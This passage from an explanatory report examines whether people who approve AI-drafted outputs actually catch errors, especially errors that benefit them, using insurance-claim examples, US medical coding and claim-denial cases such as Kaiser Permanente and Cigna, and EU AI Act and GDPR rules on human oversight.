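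For the insurance claim, the software could similarly ask the claimant to approve four rules for pricing used furniture before it prices 40 items. She would probably read the rules more carefully than 40 prices. But if one rule was too generous, she would have the same reason to leave it alone as she has with an inflated total, and it would raise the price of every item it covered.

### Signs of each cause

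The clearest sign of self-interest, rather than inattention, is that the approver catches errors that hurt her but lets through errors that help her. An inattentive approver misses both kinds. The table lists this sign and several related ones.

| What to compare | Pattern if the approver is inattentive | Pattern if the approver is self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable and unfavourable errors | She misses both at similar rates | She lets through mainly favourable errors |
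| Early and late approvals in a long session | She misses more of both as the session goes on | She keeps catching unfavourable errors |
| Before and after a break or a change in the prompt's appearance | She catches more of both afterwards | She catches no more favourable errors |
| Her own earlier estimate and the AI's figure | She accepts the AI's figure whether it is higher or lower | She accepts the AI's figure mainly when it benefits her |

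In the tax experiments, Fonseca and Grimshaw's participants left a wrong figure unchanged about equally often whether the error helped or hurt them, which suggests inertia. But Bruner and colleagues' participants complied much less when the error helped them, which suggests self-interest.

A designer should compare the rates at which approvers miss each kind of error, rather than count the errors that remain. Suppose an AI produces 90 overstated claims and 10 understated ones, and inattentive claimants miss half of each. Of the 50 flawed claims that remain, 45 favour the claimant. This imbalance comes entirely from the AI, since the claimants missed both kinds of error at the same rate, but the count alone could be mistaken for evidence of greed.

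The errors being compared also have to be of the same kind. The students in Skitka's first experiment missed about 41 percent of unannounced events but followed about 65 percent of wrong instructions, though they gained from neither kind of error. A claimant who adds a missing rug but leaves an inflated sofa price alone may be showing the same pattern rather than self-interest. Comparing inflated prices with equally understated ones avoids this problem if both are equally easy to notice.

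An increase in uncorrected errors over time can also come from either habituation or self-interest. Claimants who submit several claims may learn that nobody audits them and start leaving in more favourable errors. Habituation would make them miss more unfavourable errors as well.

Wilful ignorance is the hardest case to identify, because the approver really hasn't seen the error and may correct it if the software shows her receipt beside the inflated price. Catching more errors after a change to the screen therefore doesn't prove that she was only inattentive before. Motivated scepticism, which is checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, also leaves errors that mostly favour the approver, even though she doesn't intend to profit. The direction of the errors can show that her interests affected her review, but not that she was dishonest.

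Asking approvers whether they checked is unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. A claimant could also wrongly believe she had compared every price with a receipt.

The same study suggests that attention depends partly on motive. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may already have been more careful people. A claimant who thinks accuracy is the insurer's job may likewise pay little attention to her draft, even if she doesn't hope to gain from a mistake.

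Inattention and self-interest will often both be present, and a single claim contains too few errors to separate them. Suppose that, across many claims, approvers miss 60 percent of unfavourable errors and 90 percent of comparable favourable ones. The 60 percent rate suggests a serious problem with attention or knowledge, since approvers had every reason to catch errors that cost them money. The 30-point gap suggests that their interests also mattered. If disinterested reviewers of the same drafts missed 60 percent of both kinds, the whole gap would come from approvers letting favourable errors through. If the reviewers missed 75 percent of both kinds, half the gap would come from approvers taking extra care over their own losses.

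## Worked case: medical bills and insurance decisions

The claimant with the burst pipe approves a claim for her own benefit, but a doctor who signs a medical record usually works for an employer that gets most of any extra money. The doctor may still have reasons to let an error through, such as a bonus, a manager's disapproval or a long queue of messages. American health care provides evidence on errors in both directions. Hospitals and some insurers gain when a doctor approves too many diagnoses, and insurers that review claims gain when a doctor refuses too many payments.

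### From a conversation to a payment

Suppose a patient sees her doctor about a cough. Software called an AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts a note, which the doctor reviews and signs. A person or a second program then translates the note into standard codes for the diagnoses and services, and the clinic sends those codes to the insurer. The insurer pays according to the codes, usually without seeing the note.

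The US Government Accountability Office, which conducts research for Congress, reports in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that tools suggesting codes for a human coder to review are already widespread, and that newer ones can assign codes on their own. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

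Longer or more complex office visits have better-paid codes. For a hospital stay, recording a complication can move the patient into a better-paid group. A third system, risk adjustment, applies to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people entitled to Medicare (the government's insurance for older and disabled Americans). The government pays these insurers more for members likely to need more care.

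The US Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022), filed in a case against the health care group Kaiser Permanente, gives a simplified example. The base payment is $10,000, and a patient's age, sex and similar characteristics give her a score of 0.60, so her insurer receives $6,000. One diagnosis adds 0.30 to the score and another 0.20. If the insurer reports both, it receives $11,000 for her the following year.

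Risk adjustment has a good purpose. If insurers were paid the same amount for every member, they would lose money on sick members and try to avoid them. But risk adjustment also makes a wrong extra diagnosis a favourable error for the insurer and for any clinic that shares its revenue. Both have good reason to buy software that finds forgotten diagnoses and much less reason to buy software that finds mistaken ones.

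### Fuller notes or inflated codes

An AI scribe can raise a bill legitimately. If a doctor deals with three problems and writes down one, a scribe that records all three corrects an underpayment. A scribe can also raise a bill improperly, by listing a condition that the patient mentioned but the doctor never assessed. Both cases produce a longer note and a higher code, so billing data alone can't distinguish them.

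The largest cost estimates come from insurers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates in a press release ("New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing…") that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying research in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, but the main text doesn't show how they reached either total.

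The researchers examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where complex cases increased most, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. In the rest, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. Some gap was inevitable because the first group was selected for its large increases. To estimate the cost, the researchers compared spending with what it would have been if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. By itself, that comparison counts any real increase in illness as a change in coding.

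Their evidence on anaemia after childbirth is more specific. Among hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30 percent, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At the other hospitals, the share with the diagnosis barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. The first group may have been under-reporting anaemia at first, since it started at about half the others' rate. But catching up would explain a rise only to about 8 percent, unless the other hospitals were still missing cases.

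Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases of this anaemia with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. That is a good objection to using transfusions as the test, but it doesn't address the one audit Wennberg and colleagues report, in which an insurer compared codes with patients' charts at a single hospital system. The diagnosis had risen there from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions, and fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. The audit is their best evidence of inflated codes, but the insurer chose an extreme case and had a financial interest in the result.

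The link to AI is weaker still, because Wennberg and colleagues infer it mainly from coding changes that occurred while hospitals were adopting the tools. A separate summary, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, reports that one hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at others in the same state, but results from one hospital can't establish AI's general effect.

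Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The study has no comparison group, the rules for choosing these codes changed in 2021, and most of the period came before scribes were common. An earlier analysis by the same company found that use of one of the higher codes had also risen in doctors' offices generally, from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits between 2018 and 2023.

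Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require software companies or doctors at unrelated health systems to conspire. But if several hospitals buy tools tuned to find billable conditions, and their doctors accept most suggestions, each hospital's billing codes will rise even if nobody conspires or intends to cheat.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. According to UCSF, adopters billed 5.8 percent more units of work, worth about $3,044 per doctor a year. They also saw 2.8 percent more patients, which implies that billed work per visit rose by about 3 percent. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra services and how much from changes in coding. The adopters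 were volunteers from one health system and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

Insurers did not deny the adopters' claims more often. UCSF takes this as a sign that the AI's notes met insurers' standards, but a note can satisfy an insurer's rules and still describe an examination that never happened.

Checking whether codes are inflated requires comparing them with what happened at the visit. Recordings have made this easier, but GAO warns that some scribes may not keep them. It also reports that few independent studies have measured the tools' accuracy and that the tools' overall effect on spending is uncertain.

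### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) rejects the insurers' accusations as unsubstantiated. It mainly argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Coding rules have also changed in ways that encourage more specific and more serious diagnoses. On this view, AI helps doctors record what they already knew, while human reviewers, internal audits and legal duties guard against false claims.

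The association also says that insurers describe their members as sicker when collecting government payments than when paying hospital bills. Some use automated rules to cut payments without reading the medical record, then reverse many of the cuts on appeal. The association cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding, or reporting codes that pay more than they should, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans.

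These are strong arguments against the claim that every rise in complexity is inflation. An older population and a shift of easy cases to clinics would raise codes at nearly every hospital, which is what Wennberg and colleagues found. Neither change explains very well why one diagnosis tripled at some hospitals and stayed flat at others.

The association reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' own codes determine that index, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals merely coded them as sicker.

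Those who appeal to human validation assume that the reviewer would correct an error that benefits the hospital. A doctor has professional and legal reasons to correct it, and many doctors surely do. But her signature on a note doesn't show an insurer whether she compared it with her memory of the visit or approved it without checking.

### How Kaiser searched for missing diagnoses

Kaiser Permanente combines insurance plans with medical practices, so the same group can employ the people who operate the software, treat the patient and collect the risk-adjustment payment. The government alleged that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser added about 500,000 diagnoses to patients' records after their visits, and that Medicare paid it around $1 billion for those diagnoses.

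Medicare's rules for an ordinary outpatient visit allow an insurer to report a diagnosis only if the patient had the condition at the time and it affected the care given at that visit. A doctor may later add a note, called an addendum, to the record, but only to document what she dealt with at the visit. An added diagnosis could therefore be wrong because the patient didn't have the condition or because it didn't affect the care given.

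According to the complaint, Kaiser's programs searched patients' records for keywords, test results and medicines that suggested a diagnosis nobody had made. A later version was also meant to interpret the ordinary language of medical notes. Another program, called "refresh", listed diagnoses from roughly the previous three years that no doctor had yet recorded again in the current year. Kaiser then asked the doctor, through staff or electronic lists, to add the diagnosis. If she agreed, she could enter a short command that inserted a ready-made sentence, such as one stating that she recalled the visit.

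This software, which predated today's AI scribes, selected diagnoses for the doctor to consider but didn't add them by itself. The government alleges that Kaiser made that selection one-sided. The programs covered only conditions and patients that could bring in a risk-adjustment payment. When two auditors discussed searching for a condition linked to a deadly cancer, a manager replied that the strategy was to look only for conditions in the payment models.

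The programs also often failed to account for evidence against a diagnosis. Kaiser might run a search in January, see the patient in March and then send the doctor the January suggestion without checking what the March visit had shown. After one such request, a doctor recorded a breathing disorder that occurs only in obese people for a woman who was 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighed 108 pounds.

In Northern California, doctors found it harder to refuse a suggested diagnosis than to accept it. A doctor who added the diagnosis usually heard no more about it. A doctor who declined had to justify the decision in writing, and several colleagues who had never seen the patient could then review it. The locked field in Fonseca and Grimshaw's tax experiment similarly put the extra work on people who wanted to correct an error.

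The complaint also describes financial and time pressure. One Kaiser facility offered bonuses to doctors who dealt with more than 90 percent of the software's suggestions. Saying yes was quicker, though the bonus did not explicitly reward it. Kaiser's Northern California region tied 40 percent of facilities' performance money to how well they recorded four chosen conditions. A manager in Colorado told supervisors that a request should take no more than a minute and that she could do "two a minute".

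In Colorado, Kaiser also paid doctors to search charts by hand. In 2014 they sent 10,900 requests, which led to 9,432 added diagnoses and $17.4 million in revenue. According to the complaint, Kaiser later withdrew more than 10,000 diagnoses from this programme, so the 87 percent approval rate may not show that the searchers were usually right.

Some doctors caught errors. One replied about a patient, "Has never had stable angina, now or ever." Another asked Kaiser to stop suggesting the same wrong cause for a patient's kidney disease every year. In 2015, Kaiser's own auditors reviewed over 27,000 records with added diagnoses and found errors in about 75 percent. A review the next year found errors in around 60 percent. These audits covered only added diagnoses, and many of the errors concerned whether the diagnosis belonged to the visit rather than whether the patient had the disease.

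A comparison between regions gives clearer evidence that the requests influenced diagnoses. Kaiser ran a campaign to record cachexia, a severe wasting condition linked to illnesses such as cancer, in Northern California but not in Southern California or Colorado. Doctors in Northern California added the diagnosis after visits more than 120 times as often as doctors in the other two regions. When Kaiser reviewed the additions that followed its requests, over 90 percent of the records either lacked support for the diagnosis or contradicted its definition.

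### Kaiser's defence and the settlement

Kaiser Permanente's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss United States’ First Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2023) argues that a contradiction in a medical record doesn't prove a diagnosis false. For example, someone may have mistyped the patient's weight, or a cancer in remission may have returned. Kaiser also stresses that doctors used their own judgement and, by the government's own account, had the final say. It argues that the government would have to show that thousands of doctors had each knowingly made false diagnoses to prove a widespread scheme to report nonexistent diseases.

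The court had already dismissed most of the government's original allegations about nonexistent conditions, but it let those about cachexia in Northern California continue and allowed the government to revise the rest. Kaiser's argument shows how an organisation can use approvals in its own defence. The government objected to a system of searches, targets and requests, but Kaiser could use each signature to present the result as one doctor's clinical judgement.

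In January 2026, Kaiser's affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to resolve the allegations, and no court decided who was right about the system as a whole. The US Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* notes that the claims remain allegations and that liability has not been determined.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

The case began with lawsuits by employees. Ronda Osinek, who trained Kaiser's doctors in coding and audited their records, sued in August 2013, and James Taylor, a doctor who had directed coding in Colorado, sued the following year. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. The government can then investigate and join the case. If it joins, the whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovers. The whistleblowers'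 share of the Kaiser settlement was $95 million, or 17 percent.

A defendant who loses a False Claims Act case must pay three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The Act treats a person who acts in "deliberate ignorance" or reckless disregard of the truth as having acted knowingly, so an interested approver who refuses to check can be liable. In the earlier model, by contrast, the penalty applied only to knowing misstatements, which gave the claimant a reason not to check.

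The rewards give people inside an organisation a reason to reveal what the payer can't see. Medicare received Kaiser's diagnosis codes, but Osinek knew how doctors came to add them. In 2011, before she sued, she told executives that over half of the doctors said they felt forced to add diagnoses they had not considered or treated.

Whistleblowers also have a financial interest, since they profit if the government recovers money, so their accusations need checking too. The process is also slow. Osinek's case took more than 12 years to settle, and the government alleges that Kaiser continued the practices for at least five years after she filed it. The Act protects only government money, so it would not reward anyone for exposing the claimant's inflated $9,000 home insurance claim.

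WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* describes two smaller cases from August 2026 that also began with insiders. A former doctor at Monogram Health, which treats patients at home, filed the suit that led to a $2.4 million settlement. Complete Health, which manages medical practices, paid $14.2 million after a lawsuit by a former official of an insurer it worked with.

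### Edits without the treating doctor

The Villages Health, a medical group serving a large retirement community in Florida, received a percentage of what Medicare paid its patients' insurers. In August 2026 it agreed to a $541.5 million settlement over diagnoses reported from 2020 to 2024. Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026) reports that the government alleged employees had added diagnosis codes months or more than a year after visits, sometimes with wording that purported to show a doctor had monitored or treated the condition. The government also alleged that the doctors who had seen the patients initiated none of these edits.

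The legal accounts describe employees making the changes and don't mention AI. They still matter to designers because software with permission to edit a signed record could make the same changes much faster. If a later edit doesn't trigger a new approval, the doctor's original signature can appear to cover text she has never seen.

The case came to light when the group reported itself to the government in December 2024, not through a whistleblower's lawsuit, and the group received credit for cooperating. The government alleges that the group gained $361 million, according to Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health’s $541 million settlement highlights the cost of ‘upcoding’* (2026). Three insurers that had also received extra money because of the codes agreed to return it. They stood between the medical group and Medicare, but had little financial reason to question the invalid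 codes because each one raised their own revenue. As in the Kaiser case, the agreement resolves allegations without determining liability, according to RISE's *Chart amendments and plan repayment sit at the center*.

### When the employer gains from a refusal

An insurer's doctor can also approve a proposal from an AI or other program to refuse payment. In that case, the error that benefits her employer is denying a valid claim.

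Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica investigated such a system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The American insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare billed tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which the company would pay for them. The program marked mismatches for denial, and Cigna's doctors signed off the denials in batches. According to company records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds.

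Nobody can review a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so this was rubber-stamping even if the program was usually right. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive services, did not use AI, and affected only bills for care that patients had already received. Those points matter for how much harm a wrong denial could do, but they don't show that a doctor had considered the case. Appeals were a weak safeguard because Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of patients would challenge these denials.

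Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to continue. Under their insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge accepted that leaving this decision to the program could violate the plans' terms if the patients' allegations were true, but did not rule on whether they were.

Medicare's WISeR programme creates a similar incentive by paying technology companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent. Since January 2026, the companies have reviewed certain treatments under traditional Medicare in six states. The treatments include some skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee operations. The companies may use AI, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request doesn't qualify.

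If that share were 10 percent, refusing a $10,000 treatment could earn the company $1,000, while approving it would earn nothing. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality and speed of reviews, and doctors can resubmit or appeal a refused request, so careless refusals can cost the company money. These terms show which errors the company could profit from, but they don't show how often its clinicians make them. Requiring a clinician's decision doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the clinician works for the company.

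### What the signatures established

The table compares what a clinician's approval could establish with how the suspected problem came to light. The entries for Kaiser and The Villages Health rest on allegations that no court has tested at trial.

| Case | What the approval established | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital coding of anaemia | The hospital had accepted the diagnosis for billing | An insurer compared codes with charts at one hospital system |
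| Kaiser | A doctor had agreed to add a diagnosis | Employees sued, after doctors and internal auditors had raised concerns |
| The Villages Health | Nothing about the later edits, which the treating doctors did not initiate | The medical group reported itself |
| Cigna | A doctor had signed off a batch of denials | Reporters obtained company records and interviewed former employees |

The people who exposed these problems had seen charts, internal messages or records of how long each decision took. A payer who receives only a code and an assurance that a clinician approved it has none of these.

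Patients are also less likely to expose an inflated diagnosis than a wrongful refusal. When an insurer refuses to pay, the patient receives a bill and can appeal, though few do. But a patient may never hear about an extra diagnosis, and the government alleges that Kaiser often added new ones without telling the patient. An insurer that waits for complaints will therefore learn more about wrongful refusals than about inflated diagnoses.

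## Deciding what an approval can count as

The two sides in the Kaiser lawsuit disagreed about what a doctor's signature showed. A designer should decide what an approval counts as before anyone gives one, because other people will rely on that decision. For example, an insurer that treats the claimant's click as a check on her claim may audit fewer claims.

### Consent to one's own risks

Some people hold that approval is enough if the approver bears the consequences, because it is consent and people may take risks with their own property. If a user agrees to an AI agent's offer to delete her old holiday photographs, a second reviewer would be an intrusion. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to a related idea in aviation, "management by consent", which Billings described in 1991. This approach requires the pilot to be involved, and so to have some awareness of what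 the automation is doing.

The usual objection to treating approval as consent is that people can't consent to what they don't understand. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands, and few of them can have weighed the danger and accepted it. A defender of consent could reply that people may choose to approve without reading and accept the consequences. That is reasonable for someone who knows she is doing so and can lose only her own files. It doesn't work for a pilot, whose passengers haven't agreed to the risk, or for the claimant, whose insurer pays for the overvalued sofa.

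### A named person who answers for the result

Others value approval because it attaches a name to the result. Software can't be punished, so without a named person the people it harms may have nobody to pursue. The prospect of blame may also make the approver careful. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes an American rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. Medical Protection, which supports doctors and dentists facing legal claims, says that most current frameworks for medical AI, including its own, similarly have a clinician supervise the output, validate it and sign it off.

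Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be held accountable in the same way. But she objects that blame often falls on someone who had little control, whom she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But no instrument showed them the water level directly, and managers had let a problem with clogged pipes continue for weeks. News coverage still focused on human error.

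Certification rules can also leave the human as the only one to blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that because the autopilot had done what its certificate required, only the pilots could count as having malfunctioned. An approval log that records only "user approved" makes it easy to blame the user alone in the same way.

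Liability can also push a reviewer towards the wrong answer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid harmless after examining it, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, but overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the AI is right, liability for a delayed diagnosis. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

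These objections are weaker when applied to the claimant. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information and gained nothing from their mistake, but the claimant knows how old her sofa is, can change its price and will receive the money. Elish herself says not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame, partly because the technicians could not see the fault.

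So it is fair to hold the claimant responsible for what she could see and change. It would be less fair if the insurer had supplied software that priced the sofa as new without showing her that assumption. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* adds that responsibility is easier to divide when a tool produces one limited output, such as a risk score. It is harder to say where the claimant's part begins when an AI drafts the whole claim, because the AI also does much of the analysis.

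Even when the blame is fair, it gives the insurer someone to pursue only after it has found the error.

### Whether the reviewer could and would refuse

On a stricter view, approval counts as oversight only if the reviewer could refuse a bad output and would do so. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions for clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. These conditions cover a reviewer's ability to refuse but not her willingness, which depends on what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

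Formal authority to override an AI system is often not enough for effective oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, many employees passed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

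Reviewers may also adopt their employer's interests without being told to. The EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

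But a reviewer who does reject an AI's output can make decisions worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) cites evidence that American judges frequently override an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. These judges would pass any test based on independence, even though their overrides add bias.

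Counting refusals is also a poor test because frequent agreement can be justified. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95 percent of the time. That rate alone doesn't show that officers approved recommendations without checking them. If the system is usually right, a quota of refusals would force them to reject sound recommendations.

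A justified refusal also does not show how a reviewer would treat an error in her favour. The claimant might send back the $3,000 draft and still approve the $9,000 one.

### When a claim of human review does harm

Critics argue that a claim of human review can be worse than no claim, because it hides a lack of control. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. The policies also let institutions take credit for successes and blame their staff for failures. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

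Wilson and colleagues call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, they would also ask what effect the person has and what evidence supports it. They consider the phrase probable humanwashing if no effect is evident.

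In the insurance example, an insurer that relies on the claimant to check her AI draft can make her less likely to correct the overstatements she notices. Suppose the insurer cuts its audits from 5 percent of claims to 1 percent because customers now review every draft. In the earlier model, an audit that finds an overstatement costs the claimant $10,000, so her expected penalty falls from $500 to $100. She also treats a guilty conscience as equivalent to losing $1,000. She therefore used to correct any overstatement she noticed below $1,500, but now corrects only those below $1,100.

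None of this shows that removing the person would be better, and Green rejects that conclusion. He calls it an open question how much human oversight could improve with better design, and he mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination brought gains when the person was better than the AI. The claimant knows more than the AI about her own furniture, so she could improve the draft if she wanted to.

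An approval step may help even if no one has shown that it does, and any new step starts without evidence. It is sensible not to claim a benefit until someone has measured it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar compromise by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. For now, he would give clinicians who oversee AI clear and limited roles, with training and monitoring. In the longer term, he would have regulators evaluate medical AI as a tool that works without constant oversight by a clinician.

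### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, monitor their operation, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

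Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Neither Article applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the sections of the Act that contain them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 (National Law Review) to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

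Awareness of over-reliance is a modest requirement. In Skitka's second experiment, telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. An organisation could train its reviewers and give them an override button, and still not know whether they catch errors.

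The claimant's drafting tool is probably outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose also isn't a deployer, so Article 26 would give the claimant no duties.

### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including when the person explicitly consents.

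Read literally, the rule is easy to avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Regulators have tried to prevent this. An advisory group of European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner took the same position in 2020 on decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps. Green identifies three components of meaningful oversight in these and similar documents: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the algorithm works, and considers all the relevant information. None of the documents defines meaningful oversight precisely.

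The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The GDPR right belongs to the person the decision is about. It could help the claimant if the insurer's software rejected her claim and an employee approved the rejection without reading it. It doesn't help the insurer when the claimant approves an inflated claim without reading it, because the insurer is a company and the decision isn't about a person's rights.

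The EDPS paper sets a more demanding standard. It calls oversight meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive impact, such as preventing harm. A reviewer who had training, time and authority but never improved a decision would fail that standard. However, the paper states that it offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation can't treat its definitions as law.

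### The reviewer's financial interest

The rules deal much more with whether a reviewer is able to check than with whether she gains from not checking. As adopted in 2024, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not bar overseers from having a financial stake in the output. The Act does require independence from the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems, so its drafters could have written a similar rule for overseers. A regulator could still argue that a reviewer who earns a bonus for each approval can't provide effective oversight, but would have to rely on the Act's general wording.

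The three components that Green draws from the guidance on meaningful involvement don't include financial independence. A doctor whose employer profits from extra diagnoses could still have all three.

The EDPS comes closest to addressing the problem. It lists profit targets among the pressures that can distort a reviewer's intentions, and warns that a system and its human reviewer may both favour unfair outcomes such as excessive insurance costs. It also recommends "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that people may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. But it mostly treats the pressure as coming from an employer, whereas the claimant has no employer setting her a target and would still gain from the error.

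A designer can therefore comply with the provisions on oversight and still rely on an approver who profits from mistakes.

### A procedure for the designer

Much of the disagreement about approval comes from treating consent, responsibility and error detection as one thing. The following procedure separates them. It should be run once for each kind of error, using the earlier table of who gains and who loses.

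1. List everyone whom the error could harm.
2. If it can harm only the approver, her approval may count as consent, as long as the screen shows her what she could lose and she is free to refuse.
3. If it can harm anyone else, count her approval as authorisation, provided that the decision is hers to make. Count it also as taking responsibility for whatever she could see and change.
4. Count it as detection only if separate evidence shows that approvers with the same interest catch this kind of error. Until then, assume that they catch none, and arrange another check.

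The last step is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the approval. Green proposes something similar for governments, which would have to justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. A private insurer doesn't need public approval, but it can ask for the same evidence. An insurer that wrongly assumes claimants catch no errors pays for some unnecessary checks, but if it wrongly assumes they catch every error, the losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

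The assumption means only that the insurer can't yet tell which approvers are honest. Many are, and the assumption will seem insulting to them.

Applied to the claimant's draft and to an agent that deletes files, the procedure gives these results.

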